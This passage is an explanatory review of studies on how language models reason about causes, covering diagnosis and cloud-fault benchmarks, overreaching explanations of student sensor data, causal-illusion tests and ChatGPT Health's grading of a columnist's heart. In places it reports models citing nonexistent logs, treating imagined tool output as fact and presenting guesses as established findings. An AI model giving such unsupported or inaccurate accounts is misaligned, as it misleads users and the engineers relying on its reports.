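The strict scoring is fairer when there is only one true answer, as in clinical case reports, because any other plausible cause is then wrong. On MedCaseReasoning, a dataset of these reports, the models named the right diagnosis 37.8% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-5.6-Luna, reached 66%.

In *Wiring the 'Why'*, the survey from some of the same researchers, Salimi and colleagues tested generation and selection on nine datasets, with one fixed prompt for each and all the evidence supplied at the start. AbductionBench reuses seven of these datasets. It turns one of them, a set of patient records called DDXPlus, into an exercise in which the model has to question the patient. Salimi and colleagues had criticised single-shot tests for leaving out this step. They had also warned that a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is reasoning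 its way to an explanation.

AbductionBench supports that warning. Jev, a commercial decision system that returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text, scored 86.7% on ART and 88% on e-CARE when it picked one option, as good as many of the language models. On long detective stories, where the clues are scattered over a page or more, Jev scored 36%, while language models scored up to 73.3%. Choosing between two short explanations seems to take much less ability than working through a long case.

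### What written reasoning adds

Salimi and colleagues tested eight models on the 21 datasets that supply all the evidence at once, asking either for a direct answer or for written reasoning before the answer. Averaged over the datasets, writing out the reasoning improved four models' scores by up to 10 points and made little difference to the other four.

The averages hide large effects in both directions. Writing out the steps helped when the answer followed from a chain of premises or findings. On a set of logic problems, it raised one small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, from 13.3% to 68%, and on the case reports it raised the same model from 23.3% to 42.7%. It often hurt when the model had to come up with an open-ended hypothesis. GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 76.7% to 64.7% at proposing mechanisms in materials science, and Gemma-4-E4B fell from 40% to 2.7% on a task that asks for a missing fact in a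 small logical system. (The Qwen models often failed to finish their written reasoning in the required form, and their scores cover only the runs they completed.)

Accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. A model is likely to write more about a harder case, so this doesn't show that the extra steps lowered accuracy.

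Salimi and colleagues also had the judge look for unresolved contradictions, which are steps whose claims conflict with something later in the reasoning in a way the model never acknowledges. Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more of these from the first steps, before the model had proposed any answer. In one detective story, somebody steals a signed book. GPT-5.6-Luna concluded in its second sentence that a character named Rusty must be guilty, because the thief had left a note in a chapter that Rusty cared about. It interpreted every later clue on that assumption and did not consider who knew where the real book was hidden. On another run with the same story, it recognized that only Uncle Ezra controlled the hiding place and answered correctly.

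A first step counts as contradicted only once a later step conflicts with it, so the measure can check a finished answer but can't stop a bad one partway through. A user can still make this check. REMI's fatigue plan, for example, gave late nights as the cause, although the user had noted energy dips after decent sleep.

A model's written reasoning also does not reliably predict its answer. In a story about a murder in a department store, GPT-5.6-Luna called the actual murderer, Justin Tanner, "a likely suspect". It then wrote that it needed to check the security footage, although there was none to check, and answered that the murderer was Ed Puckett.

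### Evidence that arrives in stages

People who ask why something happened can often supply more information, and a good assistant would ask for it. Five of the datasets in AbductionBench test this. The model puts questions to a simulated patient or examiner, or runs checks on a computer system, and then gives its answer. A sixth dataset supplies the evidence in a fixed order over several turns. These were the hardest tasks of all:

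| Task | Best of eight models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in a simulated oral examination (VivaBench) | 58% | 34% |
| Diagnosis by choosing what to ask or test (Med-Inquire) | 44% | 18% |
| Diagnosis by questioning a patient (MedQDx) | 40% | 29% |
| Diagnosis from a fixed list of diseases (DDXPlus) | 44% | 33% |
| Finding a fault in cloud software | 10% | 3% |
| Naming the group behind a cyberattack, with evidence in turns (AthenaBench) | 44% | 20% |

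The models' questions became less relevant as the conversation went on. A judge with access to the right answer marked each question as relevant to it or not. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, 52% of first questions were relevant, but only 25% were relevant at the last step with enough conversations to measure. GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 37% to 18%. Part of this decline occurs because a model stops asking questions once it has understood the case, so the later steps include more of the conversations in which it hasn't. The models may also run out of useful questions.

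Only 35% of the conversations opened with a relevant question. These ended in the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. A better first question would not necessarily have improved the other conversations' results, because a model that understands the case will tend both to ask better questions and to give better answers.

AthenaBench tests whether a model revises its answer as it sees more evidence. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about a hacking group, covering its profile, motives, techniques and past attacks. The model sees about four pieces at a time and names a culprit after each batch. Eight models were tested on 50 cases each, for a total of 400 episodes. In 78.5% of episodes the model named the same group every time, although the first answer was right in only 74 of the 400. By the end, the models had corrected seven of the 326 wrong first answers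 and replaced two of the right ones with wrong ones.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on their first explanation, which is plausible, but the experiment allows other explanations. If the profile comes first, as it does in their description, the most informative evidence may already be in the first batch. A model that knows nothing about a group can't name it, however much evidence it gets. Each model also saw its own earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to repeat them. Shuffling the order of the evidence would help separate these explanations. Changing answers often is not in itself better. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-2B, switched culprits in 48% of its episodes and was never right.

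These scores are only rough estimates. With 50 cases per dataset, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and Gemini-3.8-Flash's improvement from 40% to 44% on AthenaBench amounts to two cases. Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models in the study, scored highest on DDXPlus, probably by luck. Salimi and colleagues reviewed samples of the judge's verdicts but did not measure how often the judge was right.

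The models could probably also have done better with more hidden reasoning. In the multi-turn tasks, the researchers switched it off, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, where it can't be switched off. None of the eight models was among the strongest of the time. The scores are therefore a poor estimate of what the best assistants can do, but they are decent evidence that models find it harder to gather information and revise a guess than to explain a complete record.

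### Explanations that fit equally well

A benchmark with one reference answer can't show whether a model would have thought of other explanations that fit the same observations. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the observations, and counts how many of them a model can find.

Here is a small puzzle of the same kind. A website has a database, a payment service and a web page. When engineers slow down the database, the payment service and the page both become slow. When they slow down the page, nothing else changes. Nobody has tried slowing down the payment service alone. Three causal graphs fit:

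- **Fork:** the database affects the payment service and the page separately.
- **Chain:** the database affects the payment service, which affects the page.
- **Both:** the database affects the page directly and also through the payment service.

If the true graph is the fork, an engineer who works on the payment service will not make the page faster.

Chen and colleagues ask for a number of proposals, $N$, that usually equals the number of hypotheses that fit, and calculate three scores:

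$$\text{Validity} = \frac{\text{proposals that fit}}{N} \qquad \text{Uniqueness} = \frac{\text{proposals that are not repeats}}{N}$$

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{different proposals that fit}}{\text{all hypotheses that fit}}$$

If a model answers "chain, chain, both", all three proposals fit, so validity is 100%. But one is a repeat and the fork is missing, so uniqueness and recovery are both 67%. If it answers "chain, fork" and then a graph in which the page slows down the database, uniqueness is 100%, but the last graph doesn't fit, so validity and recovery are 67%. Ordinary accuracy corresponds to validity, so a model can score perfectly on it while giving the same explanation every time.

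On causal graphs with up to six nodes, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Grok-4 found more than 99% of the graphs that fitted the observations, so Chen and colleagues gave them larger puzzles, with 160 graphs that fitted. Every proposal from all three models was still valid, but the share of fitting graphs they found fell to 71% for GPT-5, 72% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 58% for Grok-4. GPT-5 proposed repeats in place of the 46 or so graphs it missed. The same pattern appeared in puzzles about stacks of blocks. Weaker models failed on smaller puzzles. On the six-node graphs, 73% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, but it found only 7% of the graphs that fitted.

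The explanation is mostly arithmetic. If a model proposes hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$ on each independent try, the number of different hypotheses it can expect to find in $N$ tries is

$$\sum_h \left[1 - (1 - p(h))^N\right]$$

Suppose a model proposes the chain 90% of the time, both routes 8% of the time and the fork 2% of the time. In three tries, it finds an average of 1.28 of the three graphs, or 43%, even though every answer is valid. It would need 35 tries to have a better than even chance of proposing the fork.

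Asking more often is therefore inefficient, and in practice it didn't reliably work. Chen and colleagues let three models make three times as many proposals on a set of puzzles about how genes combine. Recovery rose by about 2 points for one model and fell for the other two. Making the models' choices more random didn't consistently help either.

The models also tended to give simple answers. In a separate run on the gene puzzles, none of the seven models found a valid formula with more than three logical operators until the researchers asked for formulas of a given complexity. Grok-4 then found 17% of the complex formulas, but the same instruction cut DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery from 26% to 6%.

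The study used artificial puzzles, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. Real questions also have no complete list of answers against which to count a model's suggestions. Even so, a model's second and third suggestions are weak evidence that it has considered every plausible cause. If someone asks an assistant five times why they are tired and gets "short sleep" each time, the repetition may reflect the model's tendencies more than the person's sleep. Such repetition can also leave the person with what van Fraassen called a "bad lot", a set of hypotheses that doesn't include the true one.

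### Noticing a fault and identifying it

A person can know that something is wrong without knowing the cause. For example, if a calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4 instead of 14, it may be adding before it multiplies, or it may be working from left to right. Trying 2 × 3 + 4 distinguishes the two, because a calculator that adds first gives 14 and one that works from left to right gives the correct answer, 10.

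Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, built a test called Elenchos for this kind of problem. They take a formal system, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal language for defining and applying functions), and sometimes change one or more of its rules. The model probes the system to determine whether any rules were changed and, if so, which ones. Models often detected a change but struggled to identify it. They did much worse when several changes interacted, and frequently found only some of them. More time to reason helped modestly, although Steiglechner and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

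The model in Elenchos picks its diagnosis from a fixed set of possible changes, so failing to think of the right hypothesis can't explain all of its difficulty. It also has to choose tests that distinguish the hypotheses and draw the right conclusion from the results. Few users will ask an assistant about altered rules of logic, but engineers face the same two problems whenever they get an alarm that a service is down.

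### Software failures with a known cause

Software is a good place to measure accuracy because researchers can cause the failure themselves. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 failures, using 57 types of fault, in two demonstration applications: an online shop made of 11 small services and a train-ticket system made of 41. After confirming that each fault had the intended effect, they saved the output of the usual diagnostic tools. A model can then investigate the failure from this saved record by requesting logs, settings, alerts or source code, in up to 20 steps. To succeed, it has to name both the faulty component and the type of fault, choosing each from a list of allowed answers.

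Eleven models averaged 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket system. GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop, at 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on the ticket system, at 68%. GPT-5 solved 88% of the ticket system's easy faults and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. These hard faults were slowdowns that the researchers had injected from outside, so every service looked healthy and there was no message about the cause.

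Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, got much lower figures. They ran six open models on 300 recorded faults under various conditions, for a total of 48,000 runs. The models received alerts and a map of how the parts of the system depend on each other, and had to give a ranked list of causes. The results of the two studies, and of AbductionBench's test on 50 cases from Cloud-OpsBench, are hard to reconcile at first sight:

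| Study | Models and set-up | Best share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eleven models, twelve diagnostic tools, lists of allowed answers | 78% (shop), 68% (tickets) |
| Salimi and colleagues | Eight models, hidden reasoning off or minimal, 50 cases | 10% |
| Riddell and colleagues | Six open models, alerts and a map of the system, first guess only | 31% (smaller system), 3.5% (online shop) |

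The shop in Wang and colleagues' study is the same application as the one in the last row, although the faults and the data differ. Differences between the models explain some of the gap in accuracy, since the six that Riddell and colleagues tested were fairly modest even for their time. But the set-up also matters. Wang and colleagues allowed GLM-5.1 up to 50 tool calls and compared programs for running the investigation. On the ticket system, its accuracy was 55% with a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and 67% with Codex, a program made for coding agents. Language models have no single accuracy at diagnosing software, so a team that wants to rely on a model should test it on the team's own past failures.

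Models sometimes diagnose faults more accurately with less evidence. When Riddell and colleagues withheld the records of calls between services, accuracy tended to rise, apparently because those records were noisy and distracted the models from rarer, more useful alerts. However, withholding measurements such as processor load made the models worse at finding the faulty part, and withholding logs made them worse at naming the type of fault. Some of the smaller models did worse than random guessing once they had to plan an investigation.

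### The wrong causes that models propose

The mistakes in these studies are rarely absurd. A common one is to blame the part that reports the most errors, mistaking an effect for the cause. In the ticket system, when a database shared by several services failed, their logs filled with database errors, and agents blamed one of the services that had reported the problem. Riddell and colleagues found the same error and call it "confused provenance".

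Agents also mistook one cause for another with similar symptoms. They diagnosed a bug that kept the processor busy as a shortage of computing power, and a wrongly named software image as a failure to find the server that stores it. In some investigations, the agent's own tests produced misleading evidence. If an agent tests a connection on the wrong port (the number that identifies a service on a machine), the connection fails, and the agent may report that failure as the cause of the outage.

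Other proposed causes had no evidence behind them. Riddell and colleagues list 16 reasoning failures, including citing alerts or logs that do not exist and treating the imagined output of a tool as fact. One small model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, used the tools for exploring the system in only 23% of its runs with the simpler agent. It had to guess how the fault had spread, and only about 1% of the paths it ranked first on the smaller system were possible on the map. The list also includes keeping a belief after later evidence has contradicted it, which fits what happened with the hacking groups.

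Right answers can have weak support too. Wang and colleagues worked out which facts would establish each diagnosis and checked whether the agent had collected them. In 33% of the shop cases and 29% of the ticket cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of these facts. These cases made up nearly half of its correct answers. In one investigation, an agent saw that responses from the product catalogue had slowed from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly reported a deliberate delay in the code, which it had never opened. The code contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

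Wang and colleagues checked 100 such cases from three models by hand, in case their standard was too narrow. In five, the agent had established the cause by a route they had not anticipated. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing the source, and in the other 22 it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault. Stopping at a revealing message is often a sensible shortcut that an experienced engineer may also take. But the agent presents its answer in the same form whether it has traced the fault or guessed it.

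### Whether the proposed remedy would have worked

None of these studies applied a model's remedy to a broken system to see whether it worked. Wang and colleagues limited their benchmark to diagnosis, and Riddell and colleagues scored only the cause and the path by which it spread.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it includes real remedies to compare with the ones models propose. It contains 950 reports of real incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, without any sentences that gave away the cause or the fix. Eight models proposed both from a title and a short summary. In one report, Gmail delivered messages late around the world in April 2022. A change to Gmail's configuration caused the delays, and engineers restored the service in 65 minutes by reversing it.

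The scores measure how closely a model's text resembles what the engineers wrote, which is a poor substitute for correctness. On BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words on a scale up to 100, GPT-4.1's proposed causes scored between 80 and 82 on the five sets of reports, and those of the weakest model, Ministral-8B, scored between 77 and 79. The scores of such different models are too close to show how often either was right, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong cause can score highly.

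Tran and colleagues found that models tended to suggest generic remedies where the engineers had taken specific actions. This is unsurprising, because a summary of the symptoms does not include recent changes to the system. Generic advice can still work. Reversing the latest configuration change would have fixed Gmail, even if the person doing it did not know how the change had disrupted the traffic.

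A correct diagnosis can still lack the information needed to fix the problem. In one of the ticket-system cases, the login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent confirmed that the connection failed and correctly reported an invalid port, but it never looked up the port the database was using, 3306, which anyone repairing the service would need to know.

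## How explanations claim more than the data support

GPT-5 often named the right cause of a software failure without establishing it. Researchers knew the true causes because they had caused the failures themselves. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why a student barely moved on a particular day. If an assistant blames stress, the student may be unable to disprove it, but anyone can compare the explanation with the evidence the assistant had. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 14,922 explanations and introduces a score for epistemic overreach, which means implying more than the evidence can justify.

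### Explaining a student's unusual day

The explanations are about American college students who took part in three earlier studies. Phones and other devices recorded data such as activity, sleep and phone use, and the students reported their mood from time to time.

| Dataset | University | Students | Unusual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | Dartmouth | 45 | 229 |
| GLOBEM | Washington | 237 | 300 |
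| CollegeExperience | Dartmouth | 150 | 300 |

A day counted as unusual if the student's activity, sleep or mood was well below their own recent average. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\text{value on the day} - \text{recent average}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how much the student's days usually vary. A student who averages 8,000 steps with a standard deviation of 3,000 has a z-score of −2 on a day with 2,000 steps. The cut-off was −1, which this student reaches at 5,000 steps. If someone's step counts follow a bell curve, about one day in six falls below the cut-off, or roughly one a week. Some of these days are probably due to chance and had no particular cause.

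The models received data for the unusual day and the two days before it, at three levels of detail. The basic level had only activity, sleep and mood. The middle level added signs of interaction, such as conversations, calls and screen time. The richest level added context. In StudentLife this was classes and deadlines, while in the other two datasets it was the student's location and the university's general calendar.

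Zhu and colleagues used two prompts. The "open" prompt asked what may have contributed to the unusual day, but it also told the model to be honest about uncertainty, separate observations from interpretations and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. Someone who types "why was I so inactive on Thursday?" gives no such instructions, so an ordinary question might well produce more overreach than this prompt did.

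The "bounded" prompt turned the advice into strict rules. The model could use only the listed evidence, could propose only causes traceable to it, and had to acknowledge gaps and hedge when the evidence was weak. But the traceability rule excludes a causal claim only when the cause or the effect is missing from the data. Late coffee and bad sleep both appear in the tired person's diary, so this rule would not stop a model from blaming the coffee, even though stress explains the whole pattern.

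Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano each explained all 829 days with both prompts and at all three levels of evidence, for a total of 14,922 explanations. All three models are small and were well behind the leading ones even when the study came out. The results are therefore better evidence about the cheap models a company might put in a fitness app than about the best assistants.

### Sixteen questions about each explanation

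Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the judge. It read each explanation beside the evidence and answered 16 yes-or-no questions, where "yes" meant overreach:

| Kind of overreach | Questions | What would get a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 3 | Naming a cause that the evidence doesn't support |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating a gap in the data as a sign that nothing happened |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as established |
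| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring burnout or anxiety from a few readings |

The score is the share of the 16 questions with a "yes":

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} x_k$$

where $x_k$ is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no".

Suppose a model tells the student with 2,000 steps, "You moved less because Friday's deadline had left you stressed and drained." This sentence names an unsupported cause, treats the deadline as a cause because it was close in time, and adds a mechanism that no sensor recorded. It also describes the student's state of mind and states its claims as fact, without hedging. It could get six yeses, for a score of 0.375. "You took far fewer steps than usual, and the data don't show why" would score 0.

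The averages were much lower than 0.375:

| Dataset | Open prompt | Bounded prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 42% |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 40% |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 37% |

Explanations averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 yeses with the open prompt and between 1.3 and 1.6 with the bounded prompt. These averages don't show how many explanations overreached at all, since an average of 2.7 could mean two or three yeses for every explanation, or six for fewer than half of them and none for the rest. The four questions about timing almost never got a "yes", which makes every score about a quarter lower than it would be without them.

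Unsupported causes were the most common problem. With the open prompt, the judge answered "yes" to 39% of the questions about causes in StudentLife, 30% in GLOBEM and 33% in CollegeExperience. The rates were 23% to 26% for confidence, 17% to 22% for diagnosis and only 2% to 4% for missing context. The rate for missing context may be low because both prompts instructed the models to mention gaps in the data, but a model can mention that half the data are missing and still name a cause.

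The models usually described the day correctly before claiming more than the data supported. But in one GLOBEM case, the data listed 25.67 hours of sleep for a student on a day that the researchers had flagged for poor sleep. A day has only 24 hours, so the figure is most likely a recording or processing error. GPT-5-nano compared it with the student's baseline and proposed causes for it.

### How far the scores can be trusted

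Two of the researchers independently scored 100 of the explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. Their scores had a correlation of 0.82 but differed by 0.091 on average, or about one and a half questions. That difference is larger than the bounded prompt's effect, which was between 0.052 and 0.070. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of explanations, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise, but the score of any single explanation depends a good deal on who scores it.

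Claude produced the study's scores, but this check only compared two people with each other. Claude may have been stricter or more lenient than a person would be. The file Claude worked from also had a column naming the prompt used for each explanation. If Claude scored explanations labeled "bounded" more generously, some of the improvement isn't real. Rescoring a sample with that column hidden would be an easy way to check.

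A low score doesn't make an explanation useful. Llama scored 0 for an answer that listed a student's activity, mood and six hours of sleep, and noted that the sleep was below average. The answer was accurate, but the student could already read this on the screen. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether explanations stayed within the evidence, not whether they were correct or helpful. Nobody knew why these students had moved less or slept badly. No users took part either, so we don't know whether the students would have noticed the overreach.

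### The effect of the model and of more evidence

The bounded prompt helped some models much more than others. Each cell below gives the average score with the open prompt, then with the bounded one:

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
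| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

GPT-5-nano overreached most with the open prompt, but the strict rules cut its overreach score by about 60%. Qwen improved by only 6% on CollegeExperience and had the worst scores with the bounded prompt on all three datasets. A developer who finds that a cautious prompt works should therefore retest it after switching models. The bounded prompt made Llama's score worse in a few conditions. In one case the score rose by 67%, but only from 0.016 to 0.026, an increase of about a sixth of a question.

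With the open prompt, models in two of the datasets guessed less when they had more evidence. The average score fell from 0.164 at the basic level of evidence to 0.125 at the richest in GLOBEM, and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience. In StudentLife it hardly changed, from 0.170 to 0.168.

Most of the improvement in GLOBEM came from Llama, whose score fell from 0.123 to 0.016, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. In CollegeExperience, Llama and Qwen improved but GPT-5-nano didn't. Llama's steep drop in GLOBEM may not reflect better judgment. A 3-billion-parameter model might respond to a longer prompt by reciting the data instead of explaining them, and the score can't distinguish this from restraint.

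Zhu and colleagues suggest that the risk is highest when the data are rich enough to support a plausible story but not to establish it. They think this is why StudentLife, which includes classes and deadlines, had the highest scores. The idea is reasonable, but these figures give it little support. StudentLife's scores were the same before and after the models saw any deadlines. At the basic level, all three datasets had almost the same scores, and a gap appeared only because the other two datasets' scores fell. GPT-5-nano's scores rose slightly with richer evidence in every dataset, which fits the idea, but the largest rise was about a third of a question.

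### Why "may suggest stress" can still claim too much

Many of the overreaching explanations used cautious language. Zhu and colleagues point out that "may suggest stress" can still overreach if the model has no evidence of stress, because the hedge makes the claim sound less certain without supporting it.

Some invented figures show how little support there may be. Suppose the student is stressed on 30% of days, and has a very low step count on 20% of stressed days and 16% of other days. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the student was stressed on a day with a very low count is

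$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.16} \approx 0.35$$

The probability of stress was 30% before the phone recorded any steps, and the step count has raised it to 35%. "Your low activity may suggest stress" is not exactly false, but a student who reads it will probably think the phone has detected something. One could write the same sentence about a cold, a rainy day or a phone left on the desk.

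"Is consistent with stress" is an even weaker claim, since a low step count is consistent with almost anything. The bounded prompt gave both phrases as examples of suitable hedging, so a model could follow that instruction exactly and the judge could still answer "yes."

This standard may be too strict, because some of what the study counted as overreach is probably ordinary abduction. For Peirce, a hypothesis can be worth suspecting even if the data don't record it. Zhu and colleagues asked the models what may have contributed to the day, but told the judge not to use outside knowledge or common sense in the explanation's favour. A doctor who says that people often move less when they are coming down with something is right to use outside knowledge.

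Wording can still matter. "Stress makes many people less active, but your data don't show whether you were stressed" offers the same hypothesis as "your low activity may suggest stress", but it lets the student see that the idea came from general knowledge. The shorter version presents the idea as something found in the student's own data. Designers can also separate observation from inference in the interface. Replacing "may" with a percentage would help only if the percentage were roughly accurate.

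In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, an earlier study of news headlines, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) also counted hedged claims as causal. They gave three models 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations and asked for a headline for each. One headline was "Is Your Name Niko? It Might Be Affecting Mastercard's Stock Prices!" Even with "might," this claims too much, because the correlation gives no good reason to suspect that the name has any effect. When the models wrote as journalists, 35% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines made a causal claim, hedged or not, compared with 29% of Gemini-1.5-Pro's and 17.5% of Claude-3.5-Sonnet's. A previous study had found this kind of exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

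### A pill that makes no difference

The students' data usually had little to say about stress either way. A model can also be asked about a cause when the data bear directly on it and give no reason to believe in it. A later paper with the same main title, Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025), tested this with lists of patients. The paper illustrates the idea with 200 patients, half of whom took a pill:

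| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Forty patients who took the pill got better, which sounds encouraging until one looks at the bottom row. Contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{pill}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no pill}) = 0.40 - 0.40 = 0$$

Psychologists call this a zero-contingency or null-contingency table. They use such tables to study the illusion of causality, in which people believe in a cause without evidence for it. A typical example is believing that a pill worked because you felt better after taking it.

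Contingency is not the same as causation. In the coffee diary, $\Delta P$ was 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, although coffee had no effect. Carro and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a causal relationship exists whenever the contingency is positive or negative. The contingency can also be zero when there is a real effect. If doctors gave the pill to the sickest patients, and those patients recovered at the same rate as the others, the pill might have worked. Still, the table alone gives no reason to think that the pill does anything.

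Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios of this kind, each listing 20 to 100 patients, whether they took the treatment and whether they recovered. Some treatments were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and some came from alternative medicine. Others had placeholder names such as "treatment A" or invented ones, such as "Glimber" for a disorder called "Drizzlemorn". In most versions, the researchers told the model to imagine being a doctor, and for the invented drugs they added that nobody had thoroughly validated the treatment. The model had to reply with only a number from 0 to 100 for the treatment's effectiveness, where 0 meant "non-effective", 50 "quite effective" and 100 "totally effective".

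| Model | Average rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

These figures come from ten runs of each scenario. The paper reports identical averages for a separate run with the models' randomness set to zero, which looks like a copying error. A third run at the default settings gave 75.2, 43.5 and 33.8, so the result doesn't depend on which figures are right.

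Background knowledge can't explain the high ratings, because the ratings for invented and unnamed treatments were, if anything, slightly higher than the rest. Prior evidence that paracetamol lowers fevers might justify a high rating despite poor results in one list of patients, but there is no such evidence for an invented treatment like Glimber.

Other explanations are possible, though. The models had to compare two recovery rates over as many as 100 lines without writing anything down. The order of the patients may also have misled them. In the scenario the paper prints, the list opens with 13 patients who took the medicine and recovered, and ends with the 13 who took it and stayed ill. Carro and colleagues didn't test the effect of order. They also say that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale. The study included no treatments that worked. If GPT-4o-Mini would give those about 75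 too, its problem is with reading the data or using the scale, and may not be specific to judging causes.

An answer of zero would also have been a little overconfident. With the 200 patients in the table above, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 14 percentage points either way, so the pill might have a small effect. A careful reader might answer 5 or 10, but not 75.

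Carro and colleagues conclude that their findings support the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding causality. This is more than the ratings can establish, since a model that understood causality could still fail by miscounting. The study also had no human comparison group. All three models are now old, and the researchers didn't let them reason step by step. With a table like this, it is better to ask an assistant to work out the two recovery rates before asking whether the treatment works.

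### An F for heart health

People now ask these questions about their own health. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT that could read a user's medical records and Apple Health data. OpenAI said it would help people "understand patterns over time" but was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

In January 2026, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave ChatGPT access to his records of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity (*I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, The Philadelphia Inquirer). ChatGPT gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine, called the analysis "baseless".

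Much of the grade rested on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, but the watch only estimates it. Independent researchers have found that these estimates can be too low, by 13% on average. ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgment.

ChatGPT also advised Fowler to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he asked for a chart of the whole decade, he saw large swings whenever he had got a new Apple Watch. If the new watch measured differently from the old one, the recorded heart rate would change even though his heart had not. It is easy to leave this kind of cause off a list because it concerns the instrument and not the patient. The chart doesn't prove that the watches differed, and Fowler says only that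 the devices may not have been tracking the same way. Wearing an old watch and a new one for the same week would be a good test.

ChatGPT should have told Fowler that its data were weak before it gave him an F. Only when he asked whether he really deserved a failing grade did it say no and describe the grades as "a blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". It offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records, and when he did, the grade rose to a D. ChatGPT could also decline to answer, as it did when asked to estimate the age at which Fowler might die.

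Fowler then asked for the grade several more times, and it ranged from F to B. Grades that far apart for the same heart over the same decade show that a single letter implied far more precision than the analysis had, whether or not his doctor was right. ChatGPT sometimes failed to account for his age and gender, and sometimes for recent blood tests that it had access to. Anthropic's Claude gave him a C, then grades between a C and a B− when he repeated the question.

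OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the wild swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make the answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' answers inherently vary. Both companies say their products can't replace a doctor.

This is one person's experience with an early version, and he had asked for a letter grade, which can't express uncertainty. The disagreement with his doctor is also less direct than it appears, because someone can be unfit and still have a low risk of a heart attack. His doctor ordered another blood test that included a risk factor neither chatbot had mentioned, but the column doesn't report the result.

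MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* compares Fowler's account with a much more favourable one from the same week, by Amy Gleason, an American health official whose daughter has a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had turned the daughter down because she also had ulcerative colitis. ChatGPT Health read her records and suggested that she had a different form of colitis, which would not exclude her. It also found an old biopsy report that recommended checking for autoimmune disease, a recommendation her family says everyone had missed. Anyone can confirm that recommendation by reading the report, but the new diagnosis is an inference, and MedCity News doesn't report whether a doctor confirmed it or whether the trial accepted her.

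The product has changed since then. In July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that it was opening to users across the United States, with newer models that OpenAI says are better at asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. The announcement also warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date. Schwartz's *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026) reported in November that the feature had reached Android phones. The July announcement describes extensive testing by physicians but doesn't say whether the same question now gets the same grade each time. Users can check by asking it in several new conversations. If the grades differ, users shouldn't rely on any of them, and even matching grades may be based on incorrect data.

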